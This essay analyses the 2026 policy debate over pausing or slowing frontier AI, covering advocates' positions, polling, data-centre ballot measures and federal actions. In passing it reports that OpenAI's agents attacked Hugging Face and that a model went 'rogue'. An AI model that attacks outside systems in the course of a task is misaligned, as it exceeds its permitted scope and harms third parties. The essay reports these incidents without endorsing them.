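Amodei's critics think he wants to protect Anthropic's business. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would favour established companies over new ones. It also questions METR's independence, because METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

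The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says the company has now gone public at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Investors might like a company with a reputation for caution, and a slowdown across the industry could help the leading companies keep their position.

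But Amodei asked the Senate for AI regulation in 2023, and the July incident and the acceleration that METR measured were real. The November delay also gives rivals time to catch up. His proposed law would cover only frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. The mandatory waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because it would have the most capable model to hold back. If Anthropic expects to lead, a wish to protect itself doesn't easily explain its support for the waiting period. That motive more easily explains the antitrust waiver, which would permit companies to cooperate without requiring any of them to slow down.

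### Responses from campaigners and legislators

Many people who want a pause think pacing is too weak. Zvi calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei told Good Morning America in June that a pause would work only if all of them agreed. In November he also called a pause undesirable, citing the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, reasons that would still apply if everyone agreed to stop.

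Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill 11 days after Amodei's first essay. It would permanently ban recursive self-improvement, while Amodei's waiting period would only delay a model's use in AI research. Other lawmakers questioned the antitrust waiver because it could strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Some smaller technology companies shared that concern.

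## Why do safety advocates disagree with one another?

These are the published positions of ten groups and people who want limits on advanced AI or who defend open models on safety grounds. Those marked with a dash may still have a view, since many campaigners publish only their main demands.

| Group or person | AI chips | Model weights | Pause or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No powerful chips for China (July 2026) | No ban, but mandatory tests before release (July 2026) | Slower progress without a halt (September 2026) |
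| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | Cut China off from American AI (September 2026) | – | Slow down, under a national regulator (September 2026) |
| Encode | – | Reasonable care under SB 1047 (2024), then disclosure under SB 53 (2025) | – |
| Mozilla | More computing power for start-ups (July 2026) | No "premature restrictions" (July 2026) | – |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | – | Keep the most capable weights from terrorists (2025) | Indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (November 2026) |
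| Future of Life Institute | – | Supported SB 1047 (2024) | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it (October 2025) |
| ControlAI | Licences for large data centres (October 2024) | – | No superintelligence for 20 years (October 2024) |
| PauseAI | Track chips to enforce a pause (undated) | An agency approves deployments (undated) | A treaty, never one country alone (2026) |
| MIRI | Monitor anyone with more than 16 H100s (November 2025) | – | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP (November 2025) |
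| Bernie Sanders | No new data centres until Congress acts (March 2026) | Permission to distribute advanced models (September 2026) | Pause above 10²⁵ operations and a permanent ban on superintelligence (September 2026) |

Amodei and Bannon want to keep American chips from China and to slow AI progress without halting it. PauseAI and MIRI want a halt, and they would track chips in every country, including the United States. Nobody in the table proposes banning models just because their weights are open.

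In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides the movement into two camps. He writes that Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while Camp B thinks nobody should race. People from both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. When Tegmark offered the 2025 superintelligence statement to the heads of the leading American AI companies, none signed.

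He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards, like those for medicines. That distinction fits less well now that Amodei wants Congress to require tests and waiting periods. One commenter on the post objected that Camp B combines people who never want superintelligence with people who would accept a safe one. Others answered that this difference hardly matters yet, because both groups would stop the race now.

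### Four ways to combine the policies

Amodei combines chip limits with testing and a slower pace, so that American developers can use their lead to work on safety. The plan depends on how long that lead is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

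PauseAI and MIRI want a worldwide stop to frontier development, enforced by controlling chips. They think nobody can yet build a safe superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds the first one. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 summary of the Effective Altruism Forum debate, explains that governments that joined a pause would monitor chips at home and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. China would then face export controls only if it refused to join.

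A third combination is open weights plus measures to make society more resilient, such as faster software fixes and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Its supporters expect dangerous models to spread whatever any one government does, so they would rather make attacks fail. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right about threats that society can't defend against in time, such as an engineered pandemic, but better defences could stop many cyberattacks without limits on publication.

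Encode has worked for narrow domestic rules, which are easier to pass than a ban and can give officials the evidence for stricter ones. But a weak national law can block stronger state laws. In autumn 2025 advocates argued over whether to accept such a trade, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued against it. The same problem arose with the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill that would apply much of the California and New York approach nationally. Mowshowitz warns that it would permanently override state rules and leave enforcement to one federal official, so no state could step in if that official did nothing.

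### The beliefs behind the disagreement

Suppose the United States considers pausing alone for a year. Let *Δ* be the amount by which the pause lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and *c* the amount by which it raises the chance that an authoritarian government gets the strongest AI. Let *b* be how bad that second outcome is, as a fraction of how bad the catastrophe is. The pause is worthwhile if

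*Δ* > *c* × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 10 percentage points and the pause removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 50%, as Geoffrey Irving does for extinction, gets a *Δ* of 5 points and should support the pause unless an authoritarian lead is at least half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 5% gets a *Δ* of half a point and should support the pause only if an authoritarian lead is less than a twentieth as bad. Otherwise, chip limits and testing suit them better.

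Estimates of the risk vary widely, even among people who worry about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). The 272 experts in an MIT survey thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030 (Semafor, *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*). But the survey counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

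An agreement with China would lower *c*. If China were certain to comply, *c* would be close to zero and even a small fall in risk would justify a pause. But if a broken agreement would do as much harm as pausing alone, and an authoritarian lead is half as bad as the catastrophe, someone who puts the risk at 5% should sign only if China is more than 90% likely to comply. At a risk of 50%, the pause would do at least as much good as harm however China behaved.

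The evidence about China is mixed. da Rui and Fournes note that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that a 2025 Chinese safety framework lists loss of control among the risks it tracks. They also mention a reported $295 billion plan for Chinese data centres. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic made its June proposal days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares. None of this shows whether Beijing would keep a promise it made.

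Advocates' beliefs about timing affect which measures they think are worth pursuing. PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years, but Jurkovic thinks a pause may be necessary within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, measures that companies can start now, such as outside evaluators and waiting periods, matter more than a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes accept that a pause will almost certainly need a triggering event, and want an organised movement ready to use it. Timing also affects the case for limiting data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, warn that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows it down, so laws may have to limit development directly. With more time, governments could negotiate a treaty and replace training chips with inference-only ones.

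People who mainly fear misuse have good reason to limit open weights, because nobody can cut off a terrorist's access to a model once it has been downloaded. People who mainly fear concentrated power have reason to protect open weights and to distrust an agency that decides who may train a model. Someone who came to fear concentrated power more than misuse could therefore reverse their position on open weights without changing their estimate of the total danger.

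Advocates also disagree about whether moderate or radical demands achieve more. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* praises the July 2026 staff letter because its modest request let people with different views sign it. The 2023 letter asked for much more. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the investor Reid Hoffman thought that letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, but the letter also made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

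If moderate demands work better, advocates should ask for tests and disclosure first. If companies block those anyway, advocates lose little by asking for a pause, and doing so may make the smaller demands look reasonable. Grace cares less about getting the details right because she thinks the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and she expects most badly designed rules to just slow AI down.

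### Chip controls and a treaty with China

At a Washington conference in September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both argued for restricting AI companies but disagreed about China. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party.

The two policies could work in sequence. The United States could keep its controls until China accepted inspections, then sell it inference-only chips. Amodei might still object, since an army can use inference too. China would also have to believe the offer, and a president might not be able to promise the sales if the AI Overwatch Act became law.

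American bargaining power is also limited. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China rents about 36% of its computing power in other countries. Washington can threaten to cut that off, but it can't take back chips already in China. If controls also lead China to make more of its own chips, the United States will have less to offer in a few years, and inspectors will depend more on access to Chinese factories. Someone who wants a treaty should therefore try to trade the controls for one soon. This is where the policy really conflicts with seeking a permanent American lead, which gives no reason to trade the controls at all.

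### A pause while strong weights are public

PauseAI's proposal counts any model with more than a trillion parameters as more powerful than GPT-4, so Moonshot would have needed approval to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. But a pause on training would not remove K3 from the computers that already hold it.

People could also keep modifying public models. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. A cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in about six months at 40% of peak speed. K3 wouldn't fit in that cluster's memory, but many smaller open models would.

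A pause could even eliminate the few months' head start that defenders now get from closed models. If it stopped only the largest training runs, open developers could catch up by distillation. A company could also publish a closed model's weights without any new training, so a pause would need a separate rule on publication.

On the other hand, public models would improve more slowly during a pause in frontier development, and defenders could catch up with existing dangers. A pause therefore works better alongside the resilience measures that open-weight supporters want. It does little for people who worry mainly about crimes that today's open models make possible. Those who fear that a future system will escape control see the next few generations of models as a bigger problem than today's public weights.

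### Changes of position

Hendrycks moved from narrow technical rules to what he called a "more blunt intervention", partly because companies had blocked the narrow rules for years. Another reason was that he thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, so politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

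The second reason is more important, because companies that fought narrow rules will fight a pause even harder. Narrow rules that failed to pass might still have made AI safer.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has changed his demands more than once. He organised the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but that September he told Axios that a British summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI and that China had to play a leading role. Two years later his institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is stricter than the pause but would affect far fewer systems.

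Amodei moved towards slowing down after the Hugging Face incident but still says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Sam Altman favoured regulation of powerful models in 2023, argued by mid-2025 that progress would be gradual and manageable, and supported a slower pace again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

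### Should advocates work inside AI companies?

People can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether someone inside a company can reduce the danger. Jacob Coxon, who did pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*). He said developers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but carry on because they haven't absorbed the risk or think their rivals are less responsible. Hubinger also thinks the risk is serious, but still works at Anthropic.

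CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but acknowledges that commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) argues that the value of a careful company depends on how hard the safety problem is. Such a company is valuable if careful engineering can solve the problem, but being the most careful company in the race may not be enough if the problem is much harder than that.

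The dispute became public just before Anthropic sold shares in November. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before the panel where he called for a pause.

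Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories include supporters of both slower and faster AI development, as well as co-founders of xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They could agree that Anthropic was accumulating too much power without agreeing on a policy, since some would stop every developer and others would publish more models.

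### Money and protest

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. ControlAI's explanation of its strategy includes more than 500 words criticising this funder, according to Transformer. Critics can point to the funder's links with Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky. Those links create a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that grants have changed any group's position.

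Groups that rely on other donors may have little to spend. PauseAI's $600,000 over three years is less than 1% of the $75 million that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising. PauseAI also worries about taking money from better projects. It says it would scale back or merge with another group if that happened, but admits this would be hard to detect.

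Advocates disagree most openly about disruptive protest. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi started his own outside Google DeepMind in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the press covered both strikes but neither company responded. Stop AI has targeted other advocates too. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference to call a trustee of Anthropic's oversight body a murderer.

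PauseAI uses lawful protests to show politicians how many voters care. Da Rui and Fournes think an association with violence could destroy the movement's legitimacy, so PauseAI promises to disown anyone who advocates violence. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation.

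Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws a different lesson from the attack, arguing that the movement should have built a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action, by campaigning on job losses and surveillance as well as extinction. PauseAI also wants members from across the political spectrum, but avoids associating with general anti-AI campaigns because it fears the movement would lose its focus on catastrophic risk. A broader coalition would probably have more influence over politicians, but members who joined because of job losses might settle for retraining schemes and leave before anyone negotiated a pause.

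## What have the campaigns changed in politics and law?

Like the campaigners, most Americans want slower AI development. In November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every community that held a ballot on them. The federal government has done much less and still relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll on 8 October 2026. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

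But people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. For Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September whether developers should pause to reduce the risks or continue. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% chose a pause, 31% preferred to continue and 22% didn't know. Those on the right, judged by their 2024 presidential vote, favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and those on the left by 58% to 28%. The survey began the day after Dario Amodei published his call to slow down, when the dangers of AI were prominent in the news.

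Krueger cites this poll and a Wall Street Journal poll from the same month as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause. Politico's figures support a weaker claim. More respondents chose a pause than chose to continue, but they were less than half of the sample, and the gap among respondents on the right is small enough to be due to chance.

Other wording produces a clear majority for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 adults in summer 2025. The pollster told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. 67% supported the idea and 16% opposed it. The pause was easier to accept because it was attributed to experts, had an end and covered only very capable systems. The question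 also didn't mention any downside, such as the delay to new medicines that worries Bostrom, so the result can't show how many people would still want a pause if they had to give something up.

People tend to choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and many more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which conflicts with slowing AI down unless China slows down too.

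### Questions that mention China

Support for caution seems to fall when poll questions make its possible downside clearer. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Respondents could choose the careful approach without accepting that China would take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred stricter regulation when the polling firm Change Research put the trade-off more directly in April 2026. When Politico asked about slowing down and possibly falling behind, respondents were split, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

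| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause until stronger regulations exist | 67% for, 16% against |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if China takes the lead | Majority for stricter regulation |
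| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Slow down and possibly fall behind | Split |

The polls used different samples and took place months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. A voter could also want regulation, such as strict tests, without wanting developers to slow down or stop.

Krueger says that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's split, though people may think a pause that ends when Congress passes a law would be shorter and safer than one that means falling behind China. Pausing alone is also more drastic than what PauseAI proposes, since PauseAI wants a treaty and opposes a pause by one country.

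### How worried are people, and does it affect their vote?

Campaigners often cite Politico's finding that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity. The figure combines three answers: 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In another autumn poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs. The 33% is close to the 37% who gave one of the two strongest answers to Politico, so about a third of Americans seem to take extinction very seriously, while many more think it is possible.

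In a July 2026 survey for Puck (2026), only 2% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, compared with 29% for the cost of living. But when NBC asked midterm voters in November how much AI and data centres had affected their vote for Congress, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. AI had become a bigger issue in those four months, but the questions also differed. Puck's respondents could choose only one issue, while NBC's could call several issues major. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its figure would include voters angry about electricity bills as well as those who feared extinction.

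### Were the midterms a vote for a pause?

Krueger argues that voters wanted a pause on AI itself and were not only objecting to power bills and new buildings. His main evidence is that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry.

In the 2026 US midterms, officials counted the votes on 41 data center measures, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before large industrial projects. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same tally and credits it to CNBC and Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Other trackers reached different totals, such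 as the 45 measures counted in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Many of the 40 measures are much milder than a ban. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that at least six localities chose outright bans, although its headline says all ten states voted to ban data centres. The bans in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, won more than 75% of the vote. Elsewhere, voters approved 180-day limits, required public approval before construction, or capped a site's power use, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

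The voters were also a small and unusual group. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues in More Perfect Union's advocacy newsletter, reports 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. That is well under 1% of the turnout in the previous midterms, when more than 100 million Americans voted. Residents had started more than half of the measures themselves, which suggests that many of the votes took place where people already objected to data centres.

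Opponents of data centres mostly gave local reasons. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, says in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. A poll by Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. He said in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas. These voters may also want a pause on AI, but that was not on the ballot.

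Krueger also points to candidates. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres in Texas and unseated Governor Greg Abbott, while the Republican Kelly Ayotte adopted the idea in New Hampshire and kept her job as governor. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. But they don't compare these winners with moratorium supporters who lost, or with Democrats who won without mentioning data centres, so their count can't separate the effect of backing a moratorium from a generally good year for Democrats. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal cautioned that many other issues shaped the election.

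### A construction moratorium is not a pause on AI

A moratorium on construction covers all new data centres, including those for video streaming and office software, which a pause on AI would not affect. Companies can still train stronger models in existing data centres, as they could under the national moratorium that Sanders proposed in March, and a local limit doesn't stop them from building in another state.

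Even a new data centre within a typical local cap could train a large model. If each chip needs 1.1 kilowatts, as Kimpson and colleagues' assumptions imply, 25 megawatts would supply about 23,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about eight weeks. If cooling and other equipment doubled the power needed per chip, the run would take about 16 weeks. It would use ten times as many operations as the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

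Enough local limits could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. National Law Review expects data centres that already have approval and electricity to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. The largest AI companies can best afford those rents, so the limits could strengthen the companies that many of these voters distrust.

The midterms are therefore weak evidence that voters want a pause on AI, and the polls are a better guide. But politicians may respond to Krueger's reading whether or not it is correct. He quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari as saying that a pause on advanced AI should top the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

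### Money in the campaign

The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the spending gap look large, but the companies' side lost 40 of the 41 contests, which would be striking even with a much smaller advantage. Residents who expect to pay for a data centre through their electricity bills may be hard to persuade with advertisements.

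Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, according to Mother Jones, which calls it the most any individual has ever given in one election cycle. The money went to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, so it is impossible to say how much of it was about AI policy. Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Slade and colleagues put his spending in Texas alone at $224 million, and both of his preferred candidates there lost.

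Money may matter more in Congress than it did in these towns. AI bills are technical, few voters follow them, and a company can support candidates from both parties, as AI firms reportedly did in Ohio. Groups such as PauseAI have far less money than Leading the Future can spend on elections.

### What advocates asked for and got

State laws are the advocates' clearest success. Encode co-sponsored California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act now largely matches it. Both are weaker than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Encode also co-sponsored and the governor vetoed. To get a law passed, advocates dropped the parts that developers disliked most.

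In Britain, ControlAI got its draft ban on superintelligence introduced in Parliament. That shows the group has access to lawmakers, but a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless the government supports it.

### What new models and security fears brought about

Anthropic's Mythos model did more than campaigning to bring about the federal government's main step on testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to frontier models for 30 days before release. Officials would use that time to find and fix weaknesses that the models might exploit in cyberattacks. Several experts in a set of reactions by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, link the order to Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring.

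The order gives safety advocates only part of what they want, because it concentrates on cyberattacks and developers can decline to take part. Security agencies use a classified process to decide which models the framework covers, and the benchmarks are classified too, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good. One of the Atlantic Council experts doubted that 30 days would be enough, since the government had needed about two months to organise its response to Mythos.

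By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies that followed it could share models with other governments. He called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order that created it was voluntary. The administration had exempted open-weight models in August.

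Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much harsher step, sending the export-control letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two sides disagree about why. Anthropic says officials gave it only a spoken account of a narrow way round the model's safeguards that also worked on other public models. David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, points out that neither account can be checked, because the government published no technical finding or threshold. More than 80 security specialists called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere.

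Krikorian is the technology chief of Mozilla, which supports open models and had used an early version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in Firefox. He has reason to want such models available, but his complaint about the process would hold even if the danger were real. Safety advocates want published standards and a regulator that must explain its decisions, and the letter to Anthropic provided neither. The letter did show that the US government can get a frontier model switched off within hours, which might encourage someone designing a pause. But the order worked because one American company was running the models on its own servers and chose to comply.

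In late September several heads of technology companies met Trump at the White House and signed what he called a "constitution" to police themselves. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It followed the attack on Hugging Face and calls from company leaders for slower development, so campaigners can't claim most of the credit. The external auditor resembles the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, but the accord doesn't limit the speed of development.

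### What Washington has refused

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he rejected the ban on superintelligence, saying America should lead the race. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

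Trump has kept talking to Beijing, but he has not offered China the treaty that PauseAI and MIRI want.

Advocates have had more success in Congress when their aims matched the goal of staying ahead of China. The three bills on chip exports and chipmaking machines were in the annual defence bill by early December, and they have support from people with no interest in slowing American AI. The Sanders and Casar bill has no similar route through Congress. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported its introduction on 23 September, and Krueger concedes that many people dismissed it as a way to send a message.

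The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, including the Sanders and Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. The new Congress may be friendlier to a pause, but until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law to pause AI would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. An override would require many Republican votes.
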